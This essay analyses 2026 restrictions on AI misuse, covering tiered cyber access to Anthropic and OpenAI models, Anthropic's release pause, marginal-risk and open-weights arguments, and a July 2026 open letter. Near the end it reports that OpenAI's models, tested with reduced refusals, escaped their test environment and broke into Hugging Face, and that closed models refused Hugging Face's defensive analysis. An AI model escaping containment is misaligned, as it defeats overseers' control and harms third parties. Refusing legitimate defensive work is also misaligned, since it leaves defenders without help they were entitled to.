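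- Defense covers work such as analysing malware, and is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- Red Team adds authorised attacks on systems to test their security, and only organisations can apply.
- Specialized has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

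According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model at the same price, but Fable is restricted by cyber and biology safeguards that Mythos lacks. Biomedical organisations can get Mythos through a separate verification programme.

Anthropic's case for this restriction rests on the large potential harm and on a method that spares many legitimate users, though not those who can't prove their legitimacy. A student who has never reported a flaw doesn't meet the Defense tier's requirement for researchers, and a freelance tester can't join the Red Team tier alone. The filters also still block some ordinary programmers' harmless work on secure code. Biologists were affected too, by filters that were evidently far too broad at first. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*,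 reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

The benefits to defenders have been large but incomplete. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal. Yet Anthropic (2026) wrote in October, when it launched a wider effort to help defenders, that this had not reduced cyber risk enough. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether a fix can spread easily matters here because a flaw defenders have found is still open to attack until someone writes a patch and everybody installs it.

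OpenAI has also restricted access to its models, at first under government pressure. In June 2026 it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). This restriction was blunt because it kept a general-purpose model from people with no interest in hacking.

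GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, so limiting access to it deprives ordinary users of much less. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of approved customers because of its potential for cyberattacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI plans to extend access to every customer in the Red tier of Daybreak, its access programme, which makes this a staged release within structured access. The company's test results suggest why it was careful. The model wrote working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*).

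### Anthropic's pause

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is close to the paper's norm of waiting for sufficient safeguards. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

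Of the three conditions, Amodei's reason bears most directly on targeting. A good classifier would have been the targeted measure. Without one, Anthropic used a blunt measure that withholds the new models from the general public, including honest users. The size of the potential harm therefore has to justify the pause.

Anthropic runs its models as a service and can improve the filters after release too, so pausing a release to improve them mainly averts harm that would have happened during the wait. Suppose that each week a new model with its current filters would add harm *x* beyond what existing models allow, and value *y* for its users. A pause of *n* weeks averts *nx* of harm and forgoes *ny* of value, so the ratio of harm averted to value lost is *x*/*y* however long the pause lasts. The pause is therefore warranted only if the new model, with its current filters, would do more additional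 harm than good, which is the same test as for a ban. That could well be true if *x* includes even a small chance of a catastrophe, but it is a demanding standard for a product with so many legitimate uses.

The test is easier to pass when verified defenders can use a new model while the public waits, because the pause does less harm and the flaws they fix in the meantime stay fixed after it ends. Anthropic promises members of its cyber programme new models as they come out. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, it also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

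Amodei called the delays costly, but investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is weak evidence of how investors saw the release pause, because the essay covered much else and the company had been public for less than two weeks. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In the formula, their work belongs in the fixed cost *C*. Anthropic's customers still have Fable 5.2, but while they wait they lose whatever the newer models would have added.

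## What do advocates of openness object, and what are the replies?

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet their users and pause releases because they keep their models' weights. Advocates of openness want more developers to release theirs. They object that open-weight models add little risk, that restrictions concentrate power, and that restrictions eventually fail because capabilities spread. The critics below were arguing against other proposals, one of which Anderljung co-wrote, or against restrictions on open models in general, rather than replying to "Protecting Society from AI Misuse".

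### Marginal risk

Someone who commits a crime with an open-weight model might have managed with a closed model, a search engine or an older program. Harm that would have happened anyway is no reason to withhold the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and existing technology already pose. ("Marginal" means additional here, not small.) They divide the work into six steps:

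1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk or get past those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with AI of their own.
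6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. In one of the six, from 2023, Hazell had OpenAI's models write spear-phishing emails aimed at British members of parliament. He showed that language models make such emails cheap to personalise, but not that the emails would get past existing defences. The models were also closed, so the study couldn't show that open ones are more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish on its own that open models increase the risk.

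Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, and for intimate deepfakes they found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk. People had misused Photoshop this way for years, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women, but anyone with an open image model can tune it to depict a particular person and share the tuned model with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is hopeless. Kapoor and colleagues support a crackdown on models tailored to making such images, which is close to Anderljung and Hazell's verdict on DeepNude. An open model also adds less risk when companies guard their closed models badly, as xAI did with Grok.

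Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for decades, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders also have better access to their own systems. As of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to find such flaws.

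That judgement now looks dated. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers matter for marginal risk, because an attacker who can buy illicit access to a hosted model may not need an open one. Martin gives no breakdown between the two. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Open models are therefore now part of the problem, but it is still unclear how much they add.

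The warning is stronger evidence against an assumption behind the low rating. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

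In the comments under an online summary of the paper, a reader assumed that a closed model would be easier to safeguard against phishing than an open one. One of the paper's authors replied that they had thought so too, until they looked into it. They argued that nothing in the text of a phishing email shows that it is malicious, because the danger is in the link or the attachment, which the model is never given. They added that a model that refused to write persuasive personal emails would be useless to marketers. The reader answered that a company running a closed service can also see who is logged in, what else they have asked for, and how that compares with other users.

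Anderljung and Hazell had already accepted both points in 2023. The reader's reply is strongest for bulk fraud. An account that requests 5,000 emails posing as a bank stands out, but an attacker who wants a single careful letter to a finance director looks like an ordinary user, and someone who spreads requests over many accounts is harder to spot. Neither side gave figures for how many phishers a closed service catches. The marginal risk of an open model depends largely on that number, because its developer catches none of the criminals who run it on their own computers.

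Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method can't determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff is meant to weigh them, and marginal risk helps to determine its inputs. Suppose people would do 1,000 units of harm with an open model and get 5,000 units of value from it. The Value Ratio is then 0.2. If misusers could do 900 units of that harm by other means, withholding the weights removes only 10% of the harm. If honest users could get 4,800 units of the value from a closed service, withholding removes 4% of the value. The Targetedness Ratio is therefore 2.5. The product of the two ratios is 0.5, which is below 1, so the developer should release the model.

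Now suppose that misusers could do only 500 of the harm by other means. Withholding the weights would then prevent 500 of harm, and honest users would still lose 200, so the product rises to 2.5 and the developer should not release them. Good substitutes for an open model reduce its marginal benefit as well as its marginal risk, so a low marginal risk is not enough to justify a release, at least when the benefit may be low too.

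### Concentrated power

The programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objects to how restrictions affect everyone else. His main target is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper co-written by Anderljung, who gave him a copy before its release. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and possibly licences to deploy or even develop them. Howard does not discuss the misuse paper, but much of his argument applies to structured access.

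He argues that nobody can guarantee people will do no harm with a general-purpose model, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. Such a guarantee would require keeping the model itself from the public and offering only a narrow service. But people inside the company would still have the full model, which they could study, modify, and use to build the next one faster than outsiders can. Licensing would then make it harder for competitors to enter the market and give the companies a strong reason to capture the licensing board.

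Howard also thinks people would get around the controls. In 2023 a frontier model cost perhaps $100 million to train, which thousands of companies and most governments could afford, and others could steal the weights or bribe someone for them. This fits his worry about concentration, because the rich and the unscrupulous would get the full model while law-abiding people of modest means would not. To prevent such evasion, governments would have to monitor private computers, because people can pool ordinary gaming machines to train a model.

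He prefers to regulate how people use AI, through liability and checks on sensitive equipment. If someone could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would rather secure the printers than restrict the world's computers. Anderljung and Hazell would agree about the printers, because they expect more from screening orders than from controlling drug-discovery models. They also don't require a measure to stop all misuse, and one that misses many cases can still pass their test.

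Howard's objection is stronger against the way "Protecting Society from AI Misuse" counts the losses from restrictions. He fears a loss to society as a whole when a few companies control something everyone depends on, which is different from the sum of many users' blocked requests. The framework allows for effects on third parties, so it could include this loss, but nobody knows how to quantify it and an analyst can easily leave it out. The loss is also less hypothetical than it was in 2023, now that the US government has had a say in who may use some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

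GovAI's fullest treatment of this worry came a few months after Howard's essay. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), including Anderljung and Hazell, accept that open source has done far more good than harm so far. They also see good reasons to spread influence over AI, since the leading companies are unelected and mainly serve their shareholders. But they doubt that releasing weights spreads that influence very far. Outsiders with the weights can adapt a model, but few organisations have the computing power, data and specialists to build the next one.

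The original developer can even gain influence by releasing a model, because outsiders improve it for free, the company builds their improvements into its products, and it hires people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues also point out that people can benefit from a system without having it. A laboratory could keep a drug-discovery model private while the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

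They would rather spread control by other means, such as public deliberation on major decisions, democratically chosen company boards, and regulation protected against capture. They suggest that an independent body decide which outside researchers get access to a model, because a company that chooses its own examiners may favour friendly ones. They conclude that some future models will be too risky to open-source, "at least initially".

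All this shows that open weights don't distribute power by themselves, but not that little is lost by withholding them. A board or a citizens' panel has power only as long as the company or the government listens to it, whereas nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. Anderljung and Hazell worry about this permanence, but it makes open weights valuable to someone who distrusts the company.

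### Capabilities that spread anyway

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a more careful version of Howard's point about leaks, one that doesn't depend on theft or bribery. She points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can track the frontier by watching a few huge data centres, but to keep terrorists from ever getting help with smallpox, it has to watch more and more people as the price drops.

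Suppose a capability costs $100 million to develop and the cost falls tenfold each year. A group with $100,000 can afford it after three years. If the original cost had been $1 billion, the group would wait only one year longer. An open release of the first model ends the wait, because the group then only has to run the model.

Toner calls the time between the first model with a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies fix their security, stockpiling protective equipment or screening DNA orders. She was arguing against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed preventing the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, not against GovAI. She supports limited, targeted efforts to delay the spread, and sees value in companies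 keeping frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind. Her argument therefore undermines permanent restrictions but supports temporary ones, if defenders use the time.

To see why that proviso matters, suppose defences take two years to build, and attackers with the capability do 100 units of harm a year until the defences are ready. If everyone gets the capability immediately, the harm totals 200 units. A two-year delay prevents all of that harm if defenders start work straight away, but only postpones it if they wait until the attacks begin.

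The buffer may be much shorter than two years. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, the model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out only one or two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A few months may be enough to patch a program, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Toner concedes that adaptation could fail if AI advances very fast or if the defences are too hard to build. A longer delay would then be more useful but harder to achieve.

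Anderljung has moved some way in the same direction. His 2024 paper with Bernardi, Mukobi and others puts more weight on adaptation, as a complement to controls on models. This builds on the 2023 framework, in which Anderljung and Hazell already preferred to act at the later stages of the Misuse Chain.

But it does change how to use the framework. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell treated weak defences mostly as a fact that could justify a restriction. If society can strengthen its defences, weak defences justify a restriction only for as long as it takes to strengthen them, and whoever imposes the restriction should plan for its end. Anderljung and Hazell's forecast that restrictions will be warranted more often also needs qualifying, because each restriction may be worth keeping for less time. Seger and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that models too dangerous to release may become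 safe to release as society grows more resilient.

### The 2026 open letter

These arguments became a political fight in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, technology companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

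Reports disagree about who signed, mainly because the list kept growing. The version on Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, correctly reported that day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August, the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including both companies but not Anthropic.

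The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that openness may still make AI safer. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, whereas only the owner can detect some of a closed model's failures. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. And when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models.

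An incident that same month supports the claim about defenders. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own models, with their usual refusals reduced, and the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) concludes that a vendor's safeguards mainly constrain those who comply. It still prefers tiered access with real accountability to unrestricted local models. Tiered access might have helped Hugging Face, but only if a vendor had approved the company before the attack.

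In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the company's Dario Amodei responded that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposes banning American businesses from using them, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. In the framework's terms, such a ban would have a true-positive rate near zero, and almost everyone it restricted would be an honest user.

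Amodei supports three other measures: tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the reverse in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

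Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Mishcon de Reya notes that a large company can bear the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. Anthropic's answer is to exempt less capable models. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything, since Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also sell access to closed models.

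The two sides differ most over what should happen before anyone has been harmed. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That may be reasonable for a closed model, because its developer can add a restriction once harm appears, but an open model's weights would already be public by then. Amodei would test models first, but he doesn't specify in his statement what should happen to an open model that fails. Users could remove any filters its developer added, so the only remedy is to keep the weights private, unless research produces safeguards that survive modification, which Amodei thinks is possible. Without such safeguards, a testing requirement could block the most capable open models one by one, even if open models as a category were never banned.
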